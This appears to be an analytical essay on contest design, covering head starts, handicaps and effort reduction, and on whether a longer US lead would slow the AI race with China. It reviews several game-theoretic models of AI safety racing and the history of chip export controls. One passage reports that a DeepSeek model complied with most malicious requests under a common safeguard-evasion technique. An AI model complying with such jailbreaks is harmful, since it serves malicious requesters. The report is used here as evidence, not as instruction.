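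It is unclear how much of this was sabotage. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act. Brown and Chowdhury exclude accidents but count careless riding. In the example they quote, officials suspended a jockey for letting his horse drift to the right. Evenly matched horses run closer together, so the same carelessness will cause more collisions. Brown and Chowdhury also acknowledge that officials may watch handicap races more closely.

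The study estimates that a jockey who interferes finishes 1.43 places higher than the betting odds predict. This may partly reflect reverse causation, since a horse that is running unusually well has more rivals to pass and so more chances to interfere. The study also doesn't measure how hard the horses and jockeys tried, so it can't show whether the extra interference outweighed any gain in effort. The concern about interference is reasonable wherever contestants can hinder each other, as colleagues competing for a promotion can. It matters much less for students who apply separately to a university.

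Laboratory experiments provide some support for the concern. According to Brown and Chowdhury, Fallucchi and Quercia (2018) found in an earlier version of their work that affirmative action raised the disadvantaged group's entry and performance but could also increase retaliation. Brown and Chowdhury also cite an experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues in which gender quotas increased sabotage of women by other women. The people a rule favors may therefore suffer much of the harm it causes.

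### Who enters and who wins

Most of the studies of effort give contestants no choice about whether to compete. Balafoutas and Sutter (2012) gave participants that choice and studied how affirmative action for women affected it. According to Brown and Chowdhury, women were more likely to enter competitions under these policies and performed at least as well. Niederle and colleagues studied quotas, which reserve some prizes for women instead of changing anyone's score. They also found that more women entered, and judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

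More entry can improve the quality of the winners. If able women stay out of an ordinary competition, the winners are only the best of those who entered. A policy that draws these women in may rarely need to change who wins, since many of them win on performance alone. *Gender Equality* (2012), a blog post about one such experiment, reports that many strong women entered when the rules favored women, and that strong men did not respond negatively. Under some of the policies, the winners' average ability rose, and hardly any better-qualified men lost out because of the rules.

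In Barcelona, by contrast, the winners' performance fell slightly. Nearly all the pupils had to take part, so favoritism could not bring in able contestants who would otherwise have stayed out. An organizer who wants better winners should therefore first find out whether able people are staying away. These experiments can't show how large that problem is outside the laboratory, where entering may take years of preparation and people may decide to stay out long before the contest.

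### Predictions that still need a direct test

None of these studies shows that a designer can find the best head start or handicap in practice. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the exact gap between the contestants. Calsamiglia and colleagues had to use pilot results to choose their four bonuses, and only one came close to making the typical pair even. The largest bonus was far above that level, yet it didn't cause the sharp fall in effort that theory predicts when a head start is too large. Only about 30 pupils from each school received each bonus, so the test was weak.

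The Barcelona experiment is also the only one of these studies to compare a head start with a weight on effort. It found no clear difference, although in theory the best head start beats the best handicap when the highest score wins. The studies also don't test the prediction that free tickets in a lottery replace bought ones, because neither the Munich nor the Innsbruck experiment gave any away. None of the studies combined a head start for the weaker contestant with a handicap on that contestant's effort. That design produces the most total effort in the all-pay model, but it relies heavily on the favorite responding as predicted.

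## Lowering total effort by widening the gap

When two firms lobby for the same licence, the public gains nothing from the money they spend. A designer who regards effort as wasteful or dangerous can often reduce it by favoring the contestant who is already stronger. This is useful when the designer can change the odds but can't call off the contest. A designer with full control could instead award the prize by tossing a coin, and nobody would spend anything.

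Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture a prize instead of creating something. In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (2013), Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues count two losses from it: the effort itself and the misallocation when the prize goes to the contestant who values it less. In the all-pay auction where the favorite values the prize at 10 and the underdog values it at 6, total effort averages 4.8. The underdog wins 30% of the time, and each such win loses 4 in value, so misallocation adds an average of 1.2 and brings the total loss to 6.

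### A head start for the favorite

If the favorite gets a head start of *h*, it never needs to spend more than 6 − *h*, because the underdog won't spend more than 6. In equilibrium, the favorite spends nothing with probability *h*/6 and otherwise picks any amount between 0 and 6 − *h* with equal likelihood. The underdog stays out with probability (4 + *h*)/10 and otherwise picks any amount between *h* and 6. Spending less than *h* would lose even to a favorite who spent nothing.

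If the underdog spends *y* in this range, it wins with probability *y*/6, so its expected payoff is zero. If the favorite spends *x*, it wins with probability (4 + *h* + *x*)/10, so its expected payoff is always 4 + *h*. Average effort is (6 − *h*)²/12 for the favorite and (36 − *h*²)/20 for the underdog, for a total of 4.8 − *h* + *h*²/30.

| Favorite's head start | Favorite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favorite's chance of winning | Effort plus misallocation |
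|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 4.80 | 70% | 6 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 1.75 | 3.83 | 71% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 2.10 | 78% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 91% | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

As the head start begins to grow, the favorite makes nearly all of the cuts in effort, whereas in the usual account of discouragement the underdog cuts back first. A head start of 1 lowers the favorite's effort by 0.92 and the underdog's by only 0.05.

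The head start also does little to reduce the underdog's largest efforts. With a head start of 3, the underdog no longer spends amounts below 3, but every larger amount is as likely as it would be without the head start. The underdog spends more than 5 a tenth of the time whether the head start is 0, 3 or 5. This matters to a designer who worries more about occasional all-out effort than about high average effort.

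A designer who wants to lower total effort needs less information than one who wants to maximize it, who has to match the head start to the gap in valuations. To end the contest, the head start only has to be at least as large as the underdog's valuation, and a larger one does no harm.

In the lottery contest, free tickets again replace bought ones, which is what this designer wants. Total effort starts at 3.75 and falls by one unit per free ticket until the favorite stops buying at a head start of 2.34. After that, only the underdog buys tickets, and it buys fewer as the head start grows, with 1.24 at a head start of 3 and none at 6. Konrad finds the same pattern when both sides value the prize equally. Both buy tickets if the prize is worth more than four times the head start, only the side without the head start does if the prize is worth between one and four times as much, and neither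 does if the prize is worth less than the head start.

In a lottery, giving the underdog one or two free tickets would lower effort about as much as giving them to the favorite, so the designer can reduce effort slightly without widening the gap. Ending the contest, though, would take 10 free tickets for the underdog, compared with 6 for the favorite.

*Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) finds that, in two models of contests that can end in a draw, effort falls as the tie-breaking rule gives the stronger player a greater chance of being awarded the win.

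### Handicaps that dampen effort without ending it

If the designer instead puts a weight *w* below 1 on the underdog's effort, total effort is 4.8*w* in the all-pay auction and 960*w*/(10 + 6*w*)² in the lottery. The lottery formula is the one used earlier to show how a larger weight raises effort.

| Weight on the underdog's effort | Total effort, lottery | Total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
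| 1 | 3.75 | 4.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

Both contestants keep making some effort as long as the underdog's effort has any weight above zero. If the favorite made no effort, an underdog whose effort counted for a tenth as much could win with almost none. The favorite therefore has to keep making a little effort, and the underdog keeps trying to beat it. Lowering the weight makes both contestants cut their effort by the same percentage, whereas a small head start mainly reduces the favorite's effort.

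A handicap reduces the head start needed to end the contest. Konrad shows that in an all-pay auction between two sides who each value the prize at *B*, total effort is *bB* − *a*, where *a* is the incumbent's head start and *b* is the weight on the rival's effort. If the prize is worth 10 and there is no head start, a weight of 0.5 cuts total effort from 10 to 5. A head start of 5 then ends the contest, instead of the 10 needed without the handicap. If the favorite values the prize at 10 and the underdog values it at 6, the same weight halves the head start needed from 6 to 3.

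Head starts behave more like handicaps in the contest that Knyazev and Moser study. The odds in that contest depend on the difference between the scores, and both sides exert equal effort. Their formula implies that a head start weakens each side's incentive by 64% if it gives the leader a 90% chance of winning, and by 96% if it gives a 99% chance, as long as the laggard still finds it worthwhile to compete.

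### Raising the underdog's costs

A designer who can't change the scores may still be able to make effort more expensive for one side. Suppose two contestants compete in a lottery for a prize worth 100, and a unit of output costs the favorite 1 and the underdog *c*. Each spends 100*c*/(1 + *c*)², and together they produce 100/(1 + *c*) units. These results follow from two standard models that Drugov and Ryvkin compare.

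| Underdog's unit cost | Total spending | Favorite's output | Underdog's output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 9.1 |

Doubling the underdog's cost reduces total spending by only 11%, but it reduces total output by a third. The underdog still spends as much as the favorite but produces half as much. The policy therefore does much more to reduce harm from what the contestants produce, such as weapons, than harm from the money they use up, which it reduces only a little.

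The designer could create the same two-to-one gap by halving the favorite's cost. Total spending would again fall to 44.4, but output would rise from 50 to 66.7, because the favorite would produce 44.4 units instead of 25. Strengthening the favorite is therefore a poor way to reduce output in a lottery, even though it widens the gap. (In the all-pay auction, by contrast, it always lowers total effort.)

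### When the laggard wants the prize more

Sometimes the contestant who is ahead values the prize less than the one behind. Suppose the leader in an all-pay auction values the prize at 6 and the laggard values it at 10. The leader is then the underdog because they value the prize less, so lengthening their head start levels the contest up to a point, and total effort follows the same curve as for any other head start given to an underdog.

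| Lead of the contestant at 6 | Total effort | Effort plus misallocation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.80 | 8 |
| 4 | 8.80 | 10 |
| 6 | 6.13 | 8 |
| 8 | 3.20 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |

A lead of 4 produces the worst possible result, a total loss of 10. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues show that the combined loss from effort and misallocation can't exceed the highest valuation, which is 10 here. Effort falls back to its original level at a lead of about 6.9, but the total loss doesn't do so until the lead reaches 8, because a large lead gives the prize more often to the contestant who values it less. Even a lead of 10, which ends all effort, leaves a loss of 4.

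Extending the lead can therefore raise or lower effort, depending on how large the lead already is. Extending it from 1 to 4 raises effort from 5.8 to 8.8, while extending it from 5 to 8 lowers effort from 7.5 to 3.2. A designer who doesn't know how much the laggard wants the prize can't tell which will happen.

Handicapping the laggard carries a similar risk, though a small one in the lottery. Any weight between 0.36 and 1 on the laggard's effort raises total effort by at most 7%, and a weight below 0.36 lowers it.

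Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues show that if the winner can sell the prize to the loser, both contestants compete as if the prize were worth its resale price. At a price of 8, both act as if they value the prize at 8, and giving either one a lead of *h* reduces total effort in the all-pay auction to 8 − *h*. A longer lead then always reduces total effort, and the prize always ends up with the contestant who values it more. But with no lead, total effort is 8, compared with 4.8 without resale, because the contestant who values the prize less can now sell it at a profit.

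### Rivals who take the underdog's place

Shutting out one rival may make room for another. Suppose three contestants in an all-pay auction value the prize at 10, 6 and 5. The third stays out because the other two compete too hard. If the designer deducts 6 points from the second contestant's score, the second gives up, but the third enters, and total effort falls only from 4.8 to 3.75. To bring it to zero, the designer has to give the first contestant a lead of at least 6 points over the second and at least 5 over the third.

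Removing one rival from a large field of equal contestants barely changes total effort. In a lottery contest, ten equal contestants who each value the prize at 10 spend 9 in total, and nine spend 8.89. Removing the strongest contestant can raise total effort, as it did in the earlier all-pay auction with valuations of 20, 6 and 5.

### The cost of gaining and keeping an advantage

So far the designer has created the inequality without anyone spending effort on it. Münster (2006) points out in *Contests with Investment* that, in practice, contestants often invest before a contest. If they have to compete for the advantage, the effort may just move to an earlier stage.

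Suppose two equal contestants each value a prize at 10, and the winner of a preliminary all-pay auction gets a head start of 10 in the main one. That winner then takes the prize without further effort, so the head start is worth 10 to each contestant. Their combined effort in the preliminary auction is 10, the same as if they had competed for the prize directly.

A preliminary contest for a head start also reduces wasted effort when the contestants are unequal. Suppose they value the prize at 10 and 6, and the preliminary contest awards a head start of 6. The head start is worth 10 to the favorite, who wins the prize unopposed with it and expects to gain nothing if the underdog has it. It is worth only 2 to the underdog, who would still have to compete for the prize. Their combined effort in the preliminary contest averages 1.2, and the favorite wins it 90% of the time, after which neither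 exerts any effort in the main contest. If the underdog wins it, their combined effort in the main contest averages 6.13. Total effort across both contests therefore averages 1.81, compared with 4.8 without the preliminary contest.

Keeping an advantage can also require effort, even during a long period without open conflict. In the all-pay auction, a favorite with a head start of 3 who has to commit first must exert effort of 3 to keep the underdog out, while total effort is 2.1 when both move at once. Konrad suggests Haiti as an example of an incumbent who moves first. The country had 22 rulers between 1843 and 1915, and rivals ousted eleven of them within a year. Duvalier later spent vast resources fighting all possible opposition in his first five years, and he and his family held power for more than 26 years.

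### When widening works

Widening the gap lowers total effort if the advantage goes to the contestant who is already more likely to win, given each contestant's position and how much they value the prize. The advantage must also hold against every serious rival, and the contestants must believe they can no longer compete for it.

A fixed head start also becomes less effective as the prize becomes more valuable. With a head start of 6, total effort in the all-pay auction rises from zero to 2 when the valuations rise from 10 and 6 to 15 and 9. Konrad cites evidence that, over a broad range, the risk of rebellion rises with a country's dependence on primary commodities, and infers that discovering natural resources can set off a conflict. A handicap keeps its effect because it reduces effort by the same percentage however valuable the prize becomes.

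Widening the gap lowers total effort only if it also makes effort less rewarding overall. This condition fails in Drugov and Ryvkin's counterexample, where doubling the favorite's return to effort and halving the underdog's raises total effort by 25%.

The evidence is weakest on whether favorites relax. In the Munich lottery experiment, only the underdogs reduced their effort. In the darts matches that Brox and Goller studied, throwing first makes the stronger player about 7 percentage points more likely to win, but it doesn't clearly change how well that player performs.

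This is a problem for a moderate head start. In the all-pay auction, a head start of 3 should lower total effort by 2.7, and 2.25 of that reduction should come from the favorite. The effect of a head start of 6 or more depends less on how the favorite behaves, because the underdog can't profit from competing even if the favorite makes no effort.

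## Would a longer lead slow the AI race?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to stay ahead in AI. Widening a gap can lower total effort when the advantage goes to the side already more likely to win, so a longer American lead might also calm the race. The argument needs four premises:

1. Export controls widen the gap between the US and China.
2. China, the laggard, then races less.
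3. The US, the leader, uses the slack to slow down or to invest more in safety.
4. The total risk from AI therefore falls.

"Racing" here can mean either racing effort (the money, chips and talent that developers or states put into getting ahead) or accepting more danger to move faster. A country can do less of one and more of the other.

### Who defends which premise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defends the first premise in *2028* (2026). It argues that the US and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most advanced AI if they stop Chinese developers from smuggling American chips or using them remotely in data centers abroad. They would also have to stop those developers from opening fraudulent accounts with American AI companies and training their own models on the answers, which Anthropic calls distillation attacks.

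Anthropic also defends part of the third premise. It warns that in a neck-and-neck race, American and Chinese companies would feel pressure to release models before taking prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate. But it doesn't predict that American companies would use a long lead to slow down. In its favorable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, and China doesn't have models comparable to that year's American ones until 2029 or 2030.

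Nor does Anthropic claim that China would race less. It expects tighter controls to slow China's progress, which is not the same thing. A horse carrying extra weight runs more slowly, but its jockey may ride as hard as before. (The company also has a commercial interest, since the controls hold back its Chinese competitors.)

Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a more modest case for the third premise. It estimates that the US has ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. The safety rules that American legislators were then considering would add perhaps 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round perhaps another 1%. By the same conversion, a 2% increase would shorten the lead by three to six days. The US can therefore adopt such rules without a longer lead, but this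 reasoning does not extend to a slowdown of many months.

The second premise comes from contest theory and from formal models of technology races, not from either of these advocates of export controls.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the gap depend heavily on what they count.

| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power in 2025 | About 10 times | Astral Codex Ten |
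| Computing power added in 2026, without smuggling | 31 times | Astral Codex Ten |
| The same, with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times | Astral Codex Ten |
| The same, if the US also sells China advanced chips | About 2 times | Astral Codex Ten |
| Computing power available if the US tightens its controls | About 11 times | Anthropic |
| Nvidia's output of computing power against Huawei's, 2026 | 25 times | Anthropic |
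| The same, 2027 | 50 times | Anthropic |
| Capability of the best models, 2026 | At least several months | Anthropic |

The 2026 figures with and without smuggling are projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Comparing Nvidia with Huawei doesn't measure the gap between the countries, because Chinese developers also use American chips and American developers also use chips from Google and Amazon.

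The gap in models looks much smaller than the gap in chips. If ten times the computing power gave a lead of one to two years, American models should be more than several months ahead. Anthropic blames smuggling, remote access and distillation, but the estimated lead from extra computing power may also be too high. If distillation accounts for much of the difference, export controls alone won't produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is why the company wants the government to act against distillation too. Anthropic concedes that estimates of the gap in models are uncertain. Both sources favor tighter controls, so independent estimates would be more convincing.

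### Quitting or cutting corners

An underdog in a contest quits to save effort, but most formal models of dangerous technology races leave effort out. In these models, a state races by accepting more danger, which harms it only if a disaster follows. A laggard saves no effort by quitting, so it may respond to a longer lead by accepting even more danger.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states that compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. In each period a state can wait and learn more, or use the technology now and risk a disaster that harms both. Winning is worth 0 to a state, losing −*e*, and a disaster −1. The model assumes that *e*, called the enmity between the states, is below 1, so a disaster is worse than losing.

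Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, but can make a single attempt to win now. The attempt wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise the laggard still loses. Acting is better than waiting if enmity, *e*, is greater than *d*/(*w* + *d*). With a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, the laggard acts if enmity is above 0.4. If controls reduce its chance of winning to 5% and the chance of disaster stays at 20%, it acts only if enmity is above 0.8.

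The full model, in which both states learn over time, gives a similar answer. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind for cutting corners to help, the laggard waits, and the risk is lower than if the laggard caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles by cutting corners, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case, the risk would fall if the laggard caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, but those slightly closer know they can win only by cutting corners.

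This suggests that lengthening a short lead could raise the risk at first, and that the risk would fall only once the lead was much longer. The model can't be used to estimate how many months would be enough, because it has only three levels of knowledge and doesn't link them to calendar time.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, find that a wider gap makes the leader readier to pause and the laggard less ready. Their two states are developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every economically relevant field. Each state either races or pauses to make its work safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe for everyone, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. (A state that pauses can still win, so "pause" really means slower and safer development.)

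Suppose that a safe win is worth 1, a loss is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs each state some amount *C*. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, their formulas imply these outcomes and chances of catastrophe:

| Cost of a catastrophe, *C* | Equal states | Leader wins 90% of the time if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race: 15% | Leader pauses, laggard races: 5% |
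| 2 | Both race: 15%, or both pause: 0% | Leader pauses, laggard races: 5% |
| 4 | Both race: 15%, or both pause: 0% | Both pause: 0% |

In the middle row, a laggard that pauses has a 10% chance of a safe win, worth 0.1. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 33%. Each win that way is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2, or 0.55, so racing is worth 0.18. The laggard races because pausing would almost certainly mean losing. Even if the leader would win 99% of the time when both paused, the laggard would still race with these payoffs, but the chance of catastrophe would be below 1%.

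So the second premise fails in this model, but the third and fourth can still hold. The risk falls because the leader becomes careful and usually wins. In the middle row, the gap also has a drawback, since equal states might have agreed to pause and avoided the risk altogether.

The model's most important simplification is its assumption that the race ends when one state succeeds. If the laggard later finished its own system with the same 15% risk, the leader's caution would only have postponed the danger. A laggard can also do harm without taking the lead. Anthropic reports a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers often publish their models in a form that lets anyone remove the safeguards. This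 evidence doesn't prove that being behind made them less careful.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, and each person played a company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

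The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of the experiment's currency, and players who tied shared it. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

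Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each person's general taste for risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, so their central findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them.

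The strongest pattern was that players copied their rivals. Players who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, the effect was slightly smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

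Fernández Domingos and Han also didn't design their experiment to test a longer lead. They didn't assign head starts, so players got ahead through their own earlier choices. Setbacks affected only players who won or tied, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe without danger, whereas a laggard in a real AI race might be harmed by a disaster too. Players also couldn't save money by quitting, so the results provide little evidence about whether a discouraged laggard would spend less.

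### What the leader does with its lead

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a clear reason for a leader to become more careful. In its model, each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety. If it wins, its safety level is the chance that the technology works without a disaster. Each state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *η*, where *η* again measures enmity.

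Suppose that the better performer always wins and that both states know the gap in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − *η*)*s*. The laggard would rather win with any safety level above that. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore outperform a laggard that is willing to lower its safety to (1 − *η*)*s*. This limits the leader's safety to the gap divided by *η*. At an enmity of 0.9, the results are:

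| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% |

The laggard stays reckless no matter how wide the gap is, so here too the second premise contributes almost nothing. A wider gap makes the race safer because the leader can be more careful and still win. But this holds only if the loser's recklessness does no damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both sides run dangerous tests along the way, and find that the race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety.

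The benefit of a longer lead also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably better performance wins. If luck mostly decides the race, neither side gains much by cutting corners, so both are careful and the size of the lead hardly matters. In a decisive race, a small lead is very dangerous and a large one is much safer.

For a longer lead to slow the race, both sides must also know about it. When states know only their own capabilities, weaker ones choose less safety because they can't tell whether a rival is far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, and the US, believing it was far behind, built missiles faster instead of giving up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the many countries that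 know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. Those countries also get peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons and risk retaliation if they do build them, so the gap isn't their only reason for restraint.

Export controls are public, which makes the gap in chips easier to see. Smuggling and unreleased models still hide part of the gap in capability.

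In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the leader chooses when to stop. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each stops for good, and the danger at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's level. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A firm benefits from continuing as long as the percentage gain in profit exceeds the added risk of losing everything.

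The important assumption is that further progress is worth at least as much to a firm, in percentage terms, when its rival is more advanced. Suppose that each firm's profit is its market share, that each level of lead multiplies the leader's share relative to its rival's by about 2.7, and that the danger rises by 0.1 with each level. If the rival has stopped at level 5, a firm at that level stops too. If the rival is stuck at level 3, the firm stops at 3.6, and if the rival is stuck at level 0, the firm stops at 1.6. A developer with no close rival therefore takes the technology less far.

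This supports the third premise only if the rival is stuck. Fudenberg and Koh give neither firm an initial lead, and in their model a gap opens only when one firm stops. A control would resemble the example with a stuck rival if it permanently limited how much computing power China could obtain, but not if it delayed China by 18 months, because China would keep advancing after the US had stopped.

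The US would also lose some of its lead by using it to slow down. If American companies were 18 months ahead and paused for 12 months while China continued at its previous pace, they would be 6 months ahead at the end. Anthropic's favorable scenario, in which the lead keeps growing, assumes that American companies don't use it this way.

Investing in safety without slowing down may not avoid this problem, because safer technology can also encourage more risk-taking. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, while one state is ahead, both wait if using the most advanced version they can build carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster per attempt. If safety work lowers that chance below about 17%, both use that version immediately, and the overall risk can be higher than before. Only a larger improvement in safety makes the race safer again.

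### When losing looks intolerable

A laggard is unlikely to quit if it thinks that losing would be a catastrophe in itself. The model by Stafford and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that *e* is below 1. If losing were as bad as a disaster, *e* would be 1, and the formula for a single attempt implies that the laggard would act on any chance of winning, however small. A longer lead can also raise total effort at first, as in the earlier all-pay auction where the laggard wanted the prize more than the leader did.

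Sources disagree about how much China's government wants to be first. Anthropic calls it highly motivated, noting that it has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors and began major chip programs years before the export controls. Astral Codex Ten describes it as more relaxed, saying that Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence, accept being one or two years behind on models, and hope to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the US does.

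If the second account is right, a longer lead could backfire. China would be content to follow only because it sees little advantage in being first, and an American lead that looked decisive could change its mind. Astral Codex Ten considers a similar objection, that too large a lead would move chip independence from roughly fifth to first among China's priorities. The post replies that it makes little sense to keep the lead small now so that it can be bigger later. It adds that anyone who wants a small lead can't also object that safety rules would shrink it. The second point is fair, but neither shows that China wouldn't respond to a larger lead.

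A stronger reply is that China is already trying hard. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would try to make its own chips even if the US sold it all the chips it wanted. If so, a longer lead can't provoke much more effort. But that also counts against the second premise, because several years of chip controls have evidently not persuaded China to give up.

Controls could still make China's AI less advanced even if they don't reduce China's effort. In a lottery contest, raising the underdog's costs can reduce its output much more than its spending, and the same can happen to the laggard in an AI race. A supporter of controls can therefore drop the second premise and argue that slowing China gives the US more time.

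Changing how governments see the danger may be more effective than widening the gap. In the earlier table from Roussel and colleagues, the laggard pauses when the cost of a catastrophe rises from 2 to 4, but widening the gap never makes it pause. They argue that governments increasingly take this danger seriously, citing expert warnings, international summits and new AI safety institutes. Their opinion polls are American, though, so they are weak evidence about China.

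### Rivals inside the leading country

A longer lead over China would not widen the gaps between American companies. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, the few labs at the frontier are all American, and each would still have the others close behind.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this domestic race with three identical labs and no foreign rivals. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for research. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

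When the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. If they all followed the common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The 18 months and 75% come from an illustrative scenario, so the model calculates how much the labs' incentives would have to contribute to produce such a fast race, rather than predicting how dangerous AI is.

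Labs go faster than they would under the common rule for two reasons: they compete for the prize, and each ignores the harm its own speed may cause the others. Removing the competition first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the labs already take that harm into account closes only 39%. The average is 65%, so Gan attributes most of the additional risk to the contest. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

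Competitive pressure to hurry also weakens slowly as a lab pulls ahead. Gan doesn't study labs that start with a lead, but the payoff formula gives a rough estimate. Arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds, and a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals gains only 16% less from those better odds than a lab level with its rivals would. With a two-year lead, the gain is about half as large. Even a long lead over every rival would therefore leave a lab with considerable reason to hurry.

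One lab can't solve the problem by slowing down. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule would bring. If every lab had to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would offset some of the benefit by also putting more computing power into research, and the risk would fall to 54%.

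Supporters of a longer lead can answer that one government has authority over all the American labs and could impose a common rule on them. A comfortable lead would weaken the objection that such a rule would let China win. Gan's figures give some idea of the benefit. The best common rule that delays the labs by no more than 12 months lowers the risk from 75% to 47%. If the US had a 12-month lead and used all of it this way, it would get 28 of the 69 percentage points of risk reduction that a common rule with no limit on delay could achieve. This calculation leaves out any danger from Chinese labs, which would have caught up by the end. Without a common rule, the three American labs would race just as fast as before, and the extra time would go unused.

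## Can anyone act as designer of an international AI race?

A government can set one rule for all the AI companies on its territory, but no government has that authority over both the United States and China. The theory of favoritism assumes a designer with authority over all the contestants. The designer knows roughly how strong they are, sets and announces the scoring rule before they choose their efforts, and then keeps to it. The designer also has no interest in winning the prize. In AI, the United States comes closest to this role, because American companies make the most powerful AI chips and American export rules also bind many foreign suppliers.

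### The chip controls since 2022

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from mid-2025, lists the main rules up to then. Later decisions mostly concern two Nvidia chips: the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits, and the much more powerful H200.

| Date | American decision | Handicap on China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
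| October 2023 | Adds technologies and changes the performance limits for chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Blacklists many more Chinese chip companies and controls more tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Framework, to control access to chips worldwide | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Bans exports of the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdraws the Diffusion Framework and promises a replacement | Looser |
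| July and August 2025 | Lets Nvidia sell the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow H200 sales to approved customers, for a 25% share | Looser |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review H200 applications case by case instead of presuming denial | Looser |
| July 2026 | The Commerce Department states that exports have been "minimal" | Unchanged |

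The last two rows show why the rules are a poor guide to the size of the handicap. The government had formally loosened its limits, but few chips had shipped.

### How the United States measures up

The United States can make computing power scarce and expensive in China. It can't decide how much effort China makes or who wins, and it needs its allies' help even to impose the handicap. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and the 2022 rules drew the Netherlands and Japan into the dispute against their will. In testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) explains that Chinese factories without these machines have to make advanced chips on older equipment, with more defects and higher costs. This is a handicap in the theory's sense because each dollar China spends achieves less.

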